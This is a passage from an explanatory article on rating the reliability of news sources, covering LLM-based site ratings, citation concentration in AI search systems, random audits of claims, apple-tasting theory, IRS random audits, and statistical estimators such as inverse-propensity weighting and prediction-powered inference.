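Eldifrawi and colleagues propose judging a site from its articles, with the site's name withheld. Llama 3.3 compares each article with the results of a Google search and labels it factual, mixed or misleading. It also looks for political bias, propaganda and deceptive headlines. Recent articles count for more, according to the formula:

weight = 1 / (year of the site's latest article − year of this article + 1)

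An article from the latest year has a weight of 1, and one from the year before has a weight of ½. The system adds up these weights to find, for example, what share of the site's output is factual. A decision tree, which is a short series of tests on these shares, then rates the site low, medium or high. The researchers left the site's popularity out of the final version after finding that it had almost no effect, so being little known does not in itself lower a site's rating.

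The decision tree, which was trained on MBFC's ratings, matched them for 55 of 60 test sites (92%), using articles published after the release of Llama 3.3. GPT-5.5, which rated the same sites from what it had learned about them in training, matched 56% of MBFC's ratings. Random guessing would match about 33%, because the test had 20 sites in each of three categories.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of reading the articles, because the decision tree had learned how MBFC grades from 240 other sites, while GPT-5.5 worked from a prompt. In another test, GPT-5.5 read up to five articles from each site and still matched MBFC only 59% of the time. The test of 60 sites is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 92% figure is roughly 82% to 96%. Only 30 of the sites were new, and the rest were established outlets with new articles.

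A site with few articles can still get a wrong rating by chance. In one round of testing, all 11 errors involved sites with fewer than eight articles in the data. The only Fox News article in the data was factual and unbiased, so the system rated the outlet high, while MBFC rates it low. Act.tv had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The 2025 article made up 71% of the total weight, and a single mistake about it moved the site from medium to high. With such uneven weights, the five articles carry about as much information as two equally weighted ones.

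The method can also penalise a site for publishing what nobody else has. An article counts as "mixed" if some of its information can't be verified, and the system searches Google for evidence. If a village newspaper is the only outlet to report on a council meeting, the search may find nothing to confirm its story. The newspaper could then get a lower rating for lack of evidence, much as an unknown site does when a model finds little or no information about its reputation.

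Even so, this approach can produce new labels for a site that has few readers and no previous checks, which a rating based on reputation can't do. How well those labels represent the site depends on which articles the system reads. For 111 of the 300 sites in the full data set, the articles came from existing collections, several of them built for research on fact-checking or fake news. Those articles may not be typical of what the sites publish.

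### How AI search spreads its citations

Ratings can affect which sources people see. Companies seldom reveal how their AI search systems choose sources, but outside researchers can count which sites the systems cite. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 366,087 citations in answers that 12 models gave to real users between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press received 12.2%.

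Yang measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every outlet gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if one outlet gets nearly all of them. He calculated it for each company using only the outlets that its models had cited at least once, which leaves out the outlets with the least exposure, those with no citations. Together, the models cited 1,795 news outlets. If a company's models cited U of these and their Gini index was G, the index for all 1,795 outlets is 1 − (U/1,795)(1 − G), which is shown in the last column of the table.

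| Company | Top 20 outlets' share | Outlets cited | Gini, cited outlets | Gini, all 1,795 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 707 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Google | 31.9% | 881 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 1,430 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

By Yang's measure, Perplexity's citations are spread less equally across outlets than Google's, because Perplexity's models cite many outlets only once or twice. The order reverses when the count includes outlets that each company never cited. Part of this difference could come from the amount of data, since models with fewer citations in the sample would cite fewer outlets.

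A later audit found large differences between platforms in how concentrated their citations were. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put the same questions to ten AI search platforms in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations to sites of all kinds. The top 20 sites received 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Wenxin, a platform owned by the Chinese company Baidu. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, gave 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. These systems also cited a fairly narrow set of sites repeatedly and many others only rarely.

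The audits show that exposure is very unequal, but they don't show that distrust causes it. A large news agency covers more subjects than a local newspaper, so it will more often have a relevant story. Ownership also seems to matter. Liu, Hong and colleagues found that 24.4% of Wenxin's citations went to sites owned by Baidu, nearly 14 times the share that the same sites received on other platforms. Some heavily cited sites, such as Reddit and YouTube, carry the work of many authors, so a site's large share doesn't mean that any one author is widely seen.

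The audits also do not show a complete loop from exposure to checks to trust. They count citations at one stage and do not track whether people then check the cited sites more often or whether the results change later citations. Readers may not do much of this checking. In 1,534 cases where users chose between two answers that cited news, Yang found no significant link between their choices and the quality of the outlets cited.

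It is also uncertain whether a model's rating of a source affects how often users see that source. According to Yang and Menczer, leaked instructions for popular AI systems suggest that companies tell their models to consider a source's credibility when searching the web. The companies have not confirmed this, and it is unclear how the models apply such instructions. A model that rates an unknown site low when asked directly might still cite it if the site has the only page that answers a user's question.

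## Random audits: checking some claims whatever the source's reputation

An unknown site that an AI system rates low is in much the same position as a source that an editor dropped after three checks. If the rating is wrong, it will probably stay wrong until someone checks more of the site's claims. Random audits supply those checks by selecting claims at random, each with a known probability, whatever the source's trust score.

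### Running an audit

A platform that wanted to audit a source could take these steps:

1. List every claim the source published in a given period, and save a dated copy of each.
2. Set an audit floor, such as a 2% chance of a check for every claim.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each claim, and audit the claim if its number is below 0.02.
4. Log the 2% probability, and mark the check as an audit so that nobody later confuses it with one that followed a complaint.
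5. Give the claim to a checker without the source's name.
6. Add the verdict to the record, whatever it is, and update the trust score.

The lottery picks 20 out of 1,000 claims on average, but the number is usually between 11 and 29. Drawing exactly 20 claims at random also gives each claim a 2% chance of being picked, and it makes the workload predictable.

The checker isn't given the source's name, because someone who distrusts the source may read an ambiguous sentence less generously. The source can't always be hidden, since an exclusive story identifies the newspaper that published it. The platform also has to keep results that are inconclusive or find nothing wrong. If checkers drop the audits that find nothing wrong, whether a label reaches the record again depends partly on the verdict.

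### Checking a claim without showing it to readers

One objection to giving distrusted sources more chances is that this spreads falsehoods. The objection is serious when people can learn about something only by acting on it. A lender can learn whether a doubtful applicant will repay only by making the loan, and testing a doubtful source by promoting its stories in a feed exposes readers to any that are false.

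A platform can have a checker investigate a claim while keeping it near the bottom of the feed. If a source is 50% accurate, auditing 2% of its 1,000 claims will send about ten false claims to a checker without showing them to any more readers. The platform can wait for good results before it gives the source more exposure.

Publishing an audit's verdict could still draw attention to an obscure falsehood, but the platform can publish the updated score without repeating the claim. Private audits measure only a source's accuracy, not how readers would react to it, but accuracy is what the trust score is supposed to estimate.

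### How many checks it takes

For a source with accuracy p, the number of random checks needed for a margin of error m at 95% confidence is about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a source that is 80% accurate, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 246 checks and a margin of 10 points takes about 62. An auditor doesn't know the accuracy in advance. A source that is 50% accurate needs the most checks, 385 for the 5-point margin and 97 for the 10-point margin.

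A 2% floor on 1,000 claims yields about 20 checks and a margin of error of about 17.5 points. If the source publishes 10 claims a day, the platform audits about one claim every five days and needs about 310 days to reach 62 checks. For a source that publishes one claim a day, reaching 62 checks would take eight and a half years. To do it within a year, the platform would have to audit 17% of that source's claims. A single percentage for all sources therefore gives the platform enough checks much sooner for sources that publish more.

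Correcting a very wrong score takes far fewer checks than measuring accuracy precisely. Suppose an 80% accurate source has a score of 33% after an unlucky trial. In 20 random checks, it has a 99.7% chance of getting more than half right, and that result would be enough to show that the old score was wrong.

Even so, the total number of checks can be large. A 2% minimum audit rate for 1,000 sources with 1,000 claims each means 20,000 checks. PolitiFact rated about 3,400 statements by Republicans and Democrats between January 2009 and January 2013. At that pace, 20,000 checks would take more than 23 years. A newsroom could audit only a few sources this way, unless software did much of the checking.

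### Getting more from each check

Stratifying a sample, or dividing a source's claims into groups and sampling each group separately, can reduce the number of checks needed. In the earlier example of a source with 1,000 claims, 40% of the 200 with warning signs were true, compared with 90% of the other 800. If the platform samples each group in proportion to its size, the sample can't include too many claims with warning signs by chance. The number of checks needed for a 5-point margin of error falls from 246 to about 185.

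The platform can reduce the number of checks slightly, to about 176, by devoting 29% of them to suspicious claims, which make up only 20% of all claims. The truth of these claims is harder to predict, so each check on them is more informative. The platform must then weight the two groups by their true sizes when it calculates the score. If the groups were equally accurate, sampling them separately would barely reduce the number of checks.

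Pooling results from similar sources can save more checks. Suppose a platform audits ten claims from each of 25 community newsletters. The 250 checks measure the group's average accuracy to within about 5 points if it is near 80%. If the platform also knows that the newsletters' true accuracies typically differ from that average by 5 points, that knowledge is as informative as about 63 checks on each newsletter. Combining it with a newsletter's own ten checks reduces the typical error in its score from 12.6 points to about 4.6.

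But pooling skews the scores of unusual members of the group. The combined score gives a newsletter's own ten checks a weight of only 14%, so a newsletter that is 50% accurate in a group averaging 80% would get a score of about 76%. An excellent source in a poor group would get a score that is too low. The platform also has to estimate how much the sources differ, which it can't do if it audits only a few of them.

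### Other ways to keep exploring

Bandit methods also return to options that look bad, but they are designed to find the best option and can leave the others poorly measured. Among these methods, epsilon-greedy is the closest to an audit floor. Suppose a newsroom makes 1,000 checks a month, gives 90% of them to the source with the best score and divides the other 10% at random among 50 sources. Each source gets about two random checks a month, whatever its score, and reaches 62 random checks in about two and a half years.

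Upper-confidence-bound methods, such as the UCB1 rule described earlier, add a bonus for sources with few checks. If UCB1 divides 10,000 checks between an 80% accurate source and a 60% accurate one, the worse source gets roughly 310. With 100,000 checks, it gets only about 500. A rule that reserved 2% of the checks for the worse source would give it 200 in the first case and 2,000 in the second. UCB1 is efficient for an editor who wants one good source, but it chooses based on the record rather than at random, so there is no selection probability to log.

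Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each source, draws one value at random from each range, and checks the source with the highest draw. Suppose one source has had 160 of 200 checked claims found true, and another has had one of three. If the method starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, the second source has about a 3% chance of getting the next check. If another of its claims is found false, that chance falls to about 0.8%, whereas an audit floor would keep its minimum chance of a check unchanged.

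Under all of these methods, the plain average of all checks is still biased, because good results lead to more checks. Analysts can correct for this by analysing the random draws separately or by weighting each check according to how likely it was to be made. Nie and colleagues compared their own correction with the first approach, in which the analyst keeps separate some data that played no part in the selection.

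The sources that failed the editor's three-claim trial averaged 31% on it, although they were all 80% accurate. If the editor audits 62 more claims from each, the average over all 65 checks rises to about 78%. The average for the 62 audits alone is 80%, because failing the trial didn't affect which claims the lottery drew or how many.

Random audits also have to include sources and claims a system would otherwise reject. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI systems in which a model that uses little compute predicts which tasks are worth running on one that uses much more. The first model learns only from the tasks it lets through. Choosing at random among those tasks doesn't help, because tasks below the cut-off still have no chance of running. The paper recommends either mixing in random choices from the whole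 pool or auditing rejected tasks at a known rate, but it leaves open how high that rate must be when the system and its tasks keep changing.

### Apple tasting

Computer scientists call this dilemma apple tasting. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, described a learner that accepts or rejects items one at a time and finds out whether a decision was right only if it accepted the item. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never discovers the second kind. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a spam filter, whose users rarely look at the messages it rejects.

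One of the original paper's algorithms deals with this by randomly tasting some of the apples it would have rejected, as *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) explains. The guarantee starts from a learner who sees every answer and makes at most M₊ mistaken acceptances and M₋ mistaken rejections. With T apples and answers only after tasting, a randomised learner can keep its expected mistakes to at most:

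M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The square root comes from balancing wasted tastes against wrong rejections. Suppose the learner has probability p of tasting each apple it would otherwise reject. It then wastes at most about pT tastes on rotten apples. Each error in its rule causes about 1/p wrong rejections before a taste reveals it, for a total of about M₋/p. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p is √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋).

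For 10,000 apples and M₋ = 4, the best rate of tasting is 2%, and each of the two sources of error adds 200 mistakes. For a million apples, the best rate is 0.2%, and each source adds 2,000. Total mistakes rise from 400 to 4,000, but fall from 4% to 0.4% of all decisions.

Private audits change this calculation, because a checker who investigates a false claim loses time but doesn't mislead readers. If an audit does only a quarter as much harm as wrongly hiding a true claim, the best rate in the first example doubles to 4%.

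An example from Raman and colleagues suggests why distrust is harder to correct than trust. Suppose there are endless types of apple and only one is rotten. A learner who accepts every apple makes one mistake and then knows which type to avoid. If only one type is good, a learner who rejects every apple never finds it, and one who searches for it has to taste many rotten apples. If learners were also told whether the apples they rejected were good, they would make at most one mistake in either case.

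The 1992 guarantee assumes that one of the rules the learner is considering gives the right answer for every apple. This is unrealistic for sources, since an 80% accurate newspaper can publish a true and a false story that look alike. Raman and colleagues extended the theory to noisy answers. They proved that the number of extra mistakes the learner makes, compared with the best available rule, can be kept to at most 3√(L × T × log T), where L is the number of mistakes a learner with full feedback might have to make without noise. The extra mistakes therefore become a smaller share of T as T grows.

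*Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that, when answers are noiseless, a learner that doesn't use randomness can succeed whenever a randomised one can. For some problems, though, it makes more mistakes, by a factor that grows slowly with the number of apples. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose the order of the apples, much as a company chooses which applicants to interview first. This can greatly reduce mistakes in some noiseless problems. With noisy answers, the worst-case number of extra mistakes still grows roughly with the square root of the number of apples, unless the problem is too hard to learn at all.

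### Why a fixed cut-off can't learn its way out

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies a lender that accepts applicants only if their predicted chance of repaying is above a cut-off. In one simulation, a new bank can make a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. It has applicants' credit scores, which run from 300 to 820, but doesn't know how likely people with each score are to repay. It starts by lending only to people above a certain score, then uses their repayment records to train a model and set a new lending rule.

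When the bank started with a cut-off of 650 or higher, the new rule was almost useless, however much data the bank collected. The model was trained only on people with high scores, and its predictions about everyone else were wrong. A lower starting cut-off worked better, but with any fixed cut-off the bank never learns whether the applicants below it would have repaid.

Retraining repeatedly may not help. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that a lender that starts out too strict will probably never reach the best rule if each new rule is unlikely to accept anyone the previous one rejected. Some common learning methods change a rule only when it makes errors on the labelled data, so if everyone the strict lender accepts repays, its rule stays the same. This result doesn't apply to every learner, since a model with the right assumptions could predict correctly for people it has never accepted.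 But the lender can't check those assumptions using only the accepted cases.

The solution is to give every kind of applicant some chance of being accepted. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that data collected this way are enough, in principle, to find a rule as close to the best one as the lender likes. The chance doesn't have to be one half, which they consider unacceptable in settings such as bail. The lender can accept promising applicants with certainty and use a lottery only for the rest. But if the chances are very small, the estimates become unreliable, and the lender may need an enormous amount of data.

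A platform that shows only sources with a predicted accuracy of at least 75% faces the same problem as the lender. It can audit claims from sources below that threshold without lowering it, and auditing a claim costs less than lending money to someone who may not repay it.

### Random tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has combined random and targeted audits for more than two decades. It uses targeted audits to find people who have underpaid, so averaging the results of those audits would exaggerate underpayment across the country, just as checking only suspicious claims exaggerates a source's inaccuracy. The IRS therefore also runs the National Research Program, which audits a stratified random sample of returns.

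The IRS uses its random audits both to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train a model that selects returns for targeted audits, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It doesn't use the targeted audits for either purpose. A fact-checking organisation could do the same, using random audits to score sources and to learn which claims deserve a closer look.

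Random audits are easy to cut when money is short. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the IRS's random audit program shrank from about 45,000 returns in 2001 to 14,200 in 2015 and 3,400 in 2016. The IRS blamed declining resources for the 2016 cut. The 2021 sample had 4,000 returns, but only 1,500 were drawn at random from the whole population. The IRS used an AI model to pick the other 2,500 because their filers seemed likely to owe much more tax.

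Small groups lose the most from such cuts. The program used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and GAO reports that the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500. If nothing else changes, the margin of error for that group becomes at least 2.2 times as wide. The IRS is exploring whether data from targeted audits can fill such gaps, but it would have to correct for how it chose which returns to audit.

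The pressure on resources has since grown. CFO Brew, a finance news site, reported Treasury figures showing that the number of staff who examine returns and collect taxes fell from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. New audits of individual returns fell by 30% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. These figures cover far more than the research program, but they are relevant to it because random audits also require examiners.

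Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether a single set of audits could both find unpaid tax and measure it. They used returns from random audits between 2006 and 2014 as a simulated population of taxpayers. Each year, a method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit, and the results became available a year later. The table shows averages over 20 runs. "Bias" is the average difference between the estimated and true average underpayment, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the estimates across runs.

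| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy, using a model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, random part only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The greedy method found the most money but had the largest bias. Epsilon-greedy chose about 60 of its 600 returns at random, which cost little revenue and cut the bias by more than half. An estimate from those 60 alone is unbiased in theory, and its 4.3% error came from chance. But the estimate varied widely from run to run because the sample was so small.

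Adaptive Bin Sampling, the researchers' own method, sorts returns into bins by how much unpaid tax a model predicts. It then draws more often from the high-risk bins and picks at random within each bin. Every return in the bins has a known chance of an audit, so the researchers could weight the results to get an unbiased estimate. They could also reduce the spread of the estimate by setting a minimum chance for each bin, similar to an audit floor.

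Henderson and colleagues consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public uses. But if we combine bias and spread into one typical error, epsilon-greedy with a model has the lowest, about 10%, compared with 15% for fully random audits and 25% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. A platform that cares only about being close to the truth might therefore prefer the model. This would be risky, because the researchers could measure the model's bias only because they already had a full set of random audits for comparison.

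The results may not apply directly to sources. Tax adjustments range from nothing to huge sums, which makes small samples less reliable than they are for true-or-false labels. The greedy method may also do worse elsewhere, because the pool of taxpayers changed every year, which gave the method some variety without deliberate exploration.

### Sources that try to beat the audit

Unlike the taxpayers in this simulation, a source can change its behaviour in response to audits, so even a perfectly random audit may give a misleading score.

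A source may behave well only where it expects an audit. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that a fixed schedule, such as accepting every tenth case, can also give every kind of case a chance of being accepted. But a source that knew the schedule could make every tenth claim true and the rest false, and it would score 100% on its audits when only 10% of its claims were true. The platform should therefore pick claims at random after they are published, and keep the selection secret until it has saved them. The audits should also cover every format, or a source may keep its articles accurate and put its falsehoods in videos.

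Unpredictable audits can still miss rare lies. At the 2% minimum audit rate, a source that publishes 50 false claims has a 36% chance that none of them is audited. If a source keeps what it gains from a lie after an audit exposes it, the penalty must be at least 50 times the gain to make lying unprofitable on average. A 2% audit is therefore better at measuring a source's usual accuracy than at preventing one valuable lie, and the platform still needs targeted checks on claims that could do great harm.

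A source can also raise its accuracy by adding trivial truths. Suppose 800 of its 1,000 claims are true, and it adds 1,000 correct weather reports and football scores. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and random audits will measure this correctly, but its other claims are no more reliable than before. With a 2% floor, the number of audits also doubles from 20 to 40, and half of them go to the trivial claims.

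Separate scores by topic would reveal the trick. The platform could also weight claims by their readership. If each original claim has 99 readers and each trivial one has one, the weighted accuracy is 80.2%. But a source could buy fake readers for its true claims, and a platform that audited only popular claims would again ignore the obscure ones. The platform can keep checking obscure claims by giving every claim a small minimum chance of an audit and adding extra random checks for widely read ones.

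Returning under a new name is harder to prevent. If every newcomer starts with a score of 50%, a site whose score has fallen to 30% can gain by closing and reopening under another name. Starting newcomers at 10% removes this advantage but also penalizes honest newcomers. The platform could reduce this harm by auditing newcomers more often. If it checked 20% of their claims, an honest site that publishes 10 claims a day would have about 62 checks after a month instead of about six.

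An operator can also open many sites at once and keep the ones that score well by chance. If 100 sites are each 50% accurate and the platform audits ten claims from each, five or six sites will probably score 80% or more. Further audits would lower those scores, but if the platform has already returned to auditing the minimum 2% of claims, the next ten checks on each site will take about 50 days. In that time, each site would publish about 250 false claims with the exposure of a trusted source.

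## Weighting checked claims by their chance of being checked

When a platform combines random audits with targeted checks, its record may include some claims that had a 2% chance of being checked and others that had a 50% chance. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by counting each checked claim as one divided by its probability of being checked. A claim with a 50% chance counts as two claims, and a claim with a 2% chance counts as 50, because for each such claim that is checked, about 49 others are not.

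*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) traces the idea to Hansen and Hurwitz, who suggested in 1943 that units of a type less likely to enter a sample should count for more when they do. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson showed that dividing each sampled unit's value by its exact probability of being sampled gives an unbiased estimate, now called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

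### Why the weights work

Number a source's claims from 1 to N. As before, Yᵢ is 1 if claim i is true, and Cᵢ is 1 if someone checks it. Let πᵢ be the claim's checking probability. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the source's accuracy is:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ CᵢYᵢ/πᵢ

The proof that this is right on average takes two steps:

1. For any one claim, Yᵢ is fixed and only Cᵢ depends on the lottery. Since Cᵢ averages πᵢ, the term CᵢYᵢ/πᵢ averages πᵢYᵢ/πᵢ, which is Yᵢ.
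2. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the whole estimate averages (1/N) × ΣYᵢ, the source's true accuracy.

The first step divides by πᵢ, so it requires overlap. It also requires πᵢ to be the probability the platform actually used, but it doesn't require any assumption about which claims are likely to be true.

Suppose software flags 100 of a source's 1,000 claims as suspicious. The platform checks each flagged claim with 50% probability and each of the 900 routine ones with 2% probability. Overall, 80% of the source's claims are true, but only 8 of the flagged ones are.

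| Kind of claim | Claims | True claims | Chance of a check | Expected checks | Expected true verdicts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 792 | 2% | 18 | 15.84 | 50 |
| Flagged | 100 | 8 | 50% | 50 | 4 | 2 |

The expected record has 19.84 true verdicts out of 68, so the source looks about 29% accurate. Weighting the true verdicts gives 15.84 × 50 + 4 × 2 = 800 true claims out of 1,000, the correct 80%.

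### What the weights cost

This estimate is right on average, but any one estimate can be far off. If the platform draws a separate lottery for each claim, the variance is:

variance = (1/N²) × Σ Yᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ

In the example, the standard error is 19.7 percentage points, mostly because the number of routine checks varies by chance. Suppose the lottery picks 25 routine claims instead of 18, and 22 of them (88%) are true. If 4 of 50 flagged claims are also true, the estimate is (22 × 50 + 4 × 2)/1,000, or 110.8%. The checkers found the usual share of true claims, but the estimate is too high because each true routine claim still counts as 50, even though the lottery picked more than 18.

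The Hájek estimate fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N. In the same example, the weights add up to 25 × 50 + 50 × 2 = 1,350, and the score is 1,108/1,350, or 82%. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) describes this estimate as approximately unbiased and often less variable. The paper's formula, which is accurate for large samples, gives a standard error of about 7.1 points here.

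The Horvitz-Thompson estimate also depends on whether the analyst counts true claims or false ones. Counting false claims and subtracting their estimated share from 100% gives a standard error of 7.3 points instead of 19.7, because there are fewer false claims to weight. The Hájek estimate is the same either way. Khan and Ugander's method uses the data to choose how strongly to normalise, but here it would reduce the error only from 7.1 points to 6.9.

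Even after normalising, the 68 checks are only as informative as about 31 claims drawn at random. If the platform had drawn all 68 at random, the standard error would have been about 4.7 points. The estimate of overall accuracy depends mainly on the 18 routine checks. The 50 checks on flagged claims add little to it, although they may have caught 46 falsehoods.

### Clipping

Clipping caps the weights so that no single check can dominate a score. Suppose ten of a source's 1,000 claims are in a language the checkers rarely read. Each has a 0.1% chance of being checked, while the other 990 each have a 10% chance. There is about a 1% chance that one of the ten gets checked. That claim would then count as 1,000 claims and determine about half the score. With a cap of 50, it would determine about 5%. The cap biases the score by at most about one percentage point, because the ten claims are 1%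 of the source's output.

In the main example, clipping would do more harm than good. A cap of 20 affects all the routine claims, which are 90% of the output, so the normalised score falls to about 71% on average, while the standard error falls only from 7.1 points to 6.9. Clipping is therefore safest when it affects a small share of the claims, or when those claims are about as accurate as the rest.

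An audit floor also limits the weights, but it does so by raising the checking probabilities before the lottery. With a 5% floor, no weight can exceed 20, and this causes no bias because the weights still match the real probabilities. The drawback is that the platform has to check more claims.

### Estimating the probabilities

Older records seldom include checking probabilities. If they include everything the checkers' choices depended on, an analyst can estimate the probabilities from the share of each kind of claim that was checked. If 25 of 900 routine claims were checked, the estimated probability is 2.8% and each checked claim counts as 36 claims.

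Estimated probabilities can work better than the true ones. In the unlucky draw with 25 routine checks, the 22 true verdicts now stand for 22 × 36 = 792 claims, exactly the right number. The estimated weights adjust for the fact that the lottery picked too many routine claims. The standard error is about 6.8 points, slightly below that of the Hájek estimate.

With many features, some combinations will have few claims or none, so analysts usually fit a model to estimate each claim's chance of being checked. For example, *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate each patient's chance of getting a definitive medical test. Such a model can leave out an important feature. An analyst who ignored the flags and saw only that checkers had covered 68 of 1,000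 claims would give every check the same weight, and the score would be 29% again.

### Adding a prediction

Doubly robust estimators combine the weights with a model that predicts each claim's chance of being true. If mᵢ is the prediction for claim i, the most common version is:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [mᵢ + Cᵢ(Yᵢ − mᵢ)/πᵢ]

The estimate starts from the average prediction for all claims, checked or not. It then uses the checked claims to measure how wrong the predictions were, and weights those errors in the usual way.

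Suppose the model gives routine claims a 70% chance of being true and flagged ones 30%, when the real figures are 88% and 8%. The average prediction is 66%. The checks show the model is 18 points too low on routine claims and 22 points too high on flagged ones. With the right weights, the correction is 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 22 = 14 points, which brings the estimate to 80%.

If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the prediction errors within each kind of claim average zero, so it doesn't matter how the analyst weights them. The estimate therefore converges to the right answer if either the weights or the predictions are correct. If both are wrong, it may not. For example, with the bad predictions above and the same weight for every check, the estimate would be about 55%.

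If claims were checked for a reason that wasn't recorded, both the weights and the predictions can be wrong, because the analyst usually trains the prediction model on checked claims. Ulichney and Coston combine weights and predictions to estimate how well a model will perform in a new population, and they also have to assume that selection depended only on recorded features. In their tests on a database of hospital records, the combined method tracked the model's true error more closely than methods that corrected only for selective labels or only for the change of population.

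### An AI judge for every claim

Prediction-powered inference uses an AI system to label every claim and a smaller set of human checks to correct the AI's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average by taking the AI's average label and subtracting its average error on the claims that people also checked. They point out that survey statisticians already used this formula and called it the "difference estimator".

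Suppose an AI judge labels 77% of a source's 1,000 claims true. Checkers audit 100 of the claims at random and find 80 true, but the judge labelled only 77 of those 100 true. The judge's figure for the audited claims is 3 points too low, so the analyst adds 3 points to its overall figure and gets a corrected score of 80%. This method works even if the judge is biased, as long as the audited claims are a random sample and the judge wasn't trained on the verdicts used to correct it. A judge trained on those verdicts might make unusually few errors on the audited claims, which would make the correction too small.

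The method saves checks only if the judge's errors vary less than the verdicts themselves. *PPI++* (2023) notes that inaccurate predictions can make the result less precise than human labels alone, and introduces a multiplier, λ, to control how much the judge contributes:

score = average verdict on audited claims + λ × (judge's average on all claims − judge's average on audited claims)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The best value depends on how closely those labels follow the verdicts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the judge's labels explain.

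The table applies these results to three hypothetical judges of a source that is 80% accurate. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that the variance of a judge's errors is its error rate minus the square of its bias. The last two columns show how many random audits the platform needs for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Without a judge, it needs 246 audits.

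| True claims labelled true | False claims labelled false | Labels that are correct | Audits with λ = 1 | Audits with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 75 | 66 |
| 95% | 50% | 86% | 210 | 180 |
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 377 | 221 |

The second judge is right 86% of the time but saves few audits because it misses half of the false claims. A program that labelled everything true would be right 80% of the time and save no audits. The third judge makes matters worse unless the analyst reduces its influence.

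A judge can't fully replace the audits. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a cheaper kind of human judgement, in which a person only decides which of two AI labels is closer to the truth. These comparisons can make a budget go further, but the paper shows that the estimate doesn't converge to the right answer, however much data there is, unless people also supply a reasonable share of true labels.

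### Choosing which claims to audit

The platform needs even fewer checks if it focuses them on claims where the AI judge's predictions are uncertain. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposes collecting labels where a model is uncertain and relying on its predictions where it is confident. Inverse-propensity weights then correct for the uneven selection.

This can backfire if the model is confident about claims it gets wrong. Those claims are unlikely to be audited, so any error an audit finds among them gets a large weight. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make estimates very noisy, and its method moves the audit probabilities closer to uniform.

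Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* that the best audit probability is proportional to how unpredictable the human label is, given everything known about the claim, within limits set by an audit floor and a budget. In their simulations, a rule that learned this unpredictability from earlier audits needed 10.4% fewer human labels than uniform auditing to reach a given precision. Auditing the items on which three AI judges disagreed did markedly worse than uniform auditing. Judges can all agree on a wrong label or disagree about an item that people find easy.

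### When the probabilities depend on past results

The weights still work when checking probabilities depend on earlier verdicts, as long as the platform fixes each claim's probability before it runs the lottery for that claim. The proof is the same, except that it treats the claims one at a time and takes all earlier results as given.

Suppose a platform always checks the first claim from an 80% accurate source. If that claim is true, the platform also checks the second. If it is false, the second claim has only a 10% chance of a check. The plain average of the checks is 72.8% in expectation, because of the hot stove effect. The weighted estimate is 80% in expectation, but it can take only four values:

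| Weighted estimate | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 64% |
| 500% | 1.6% |

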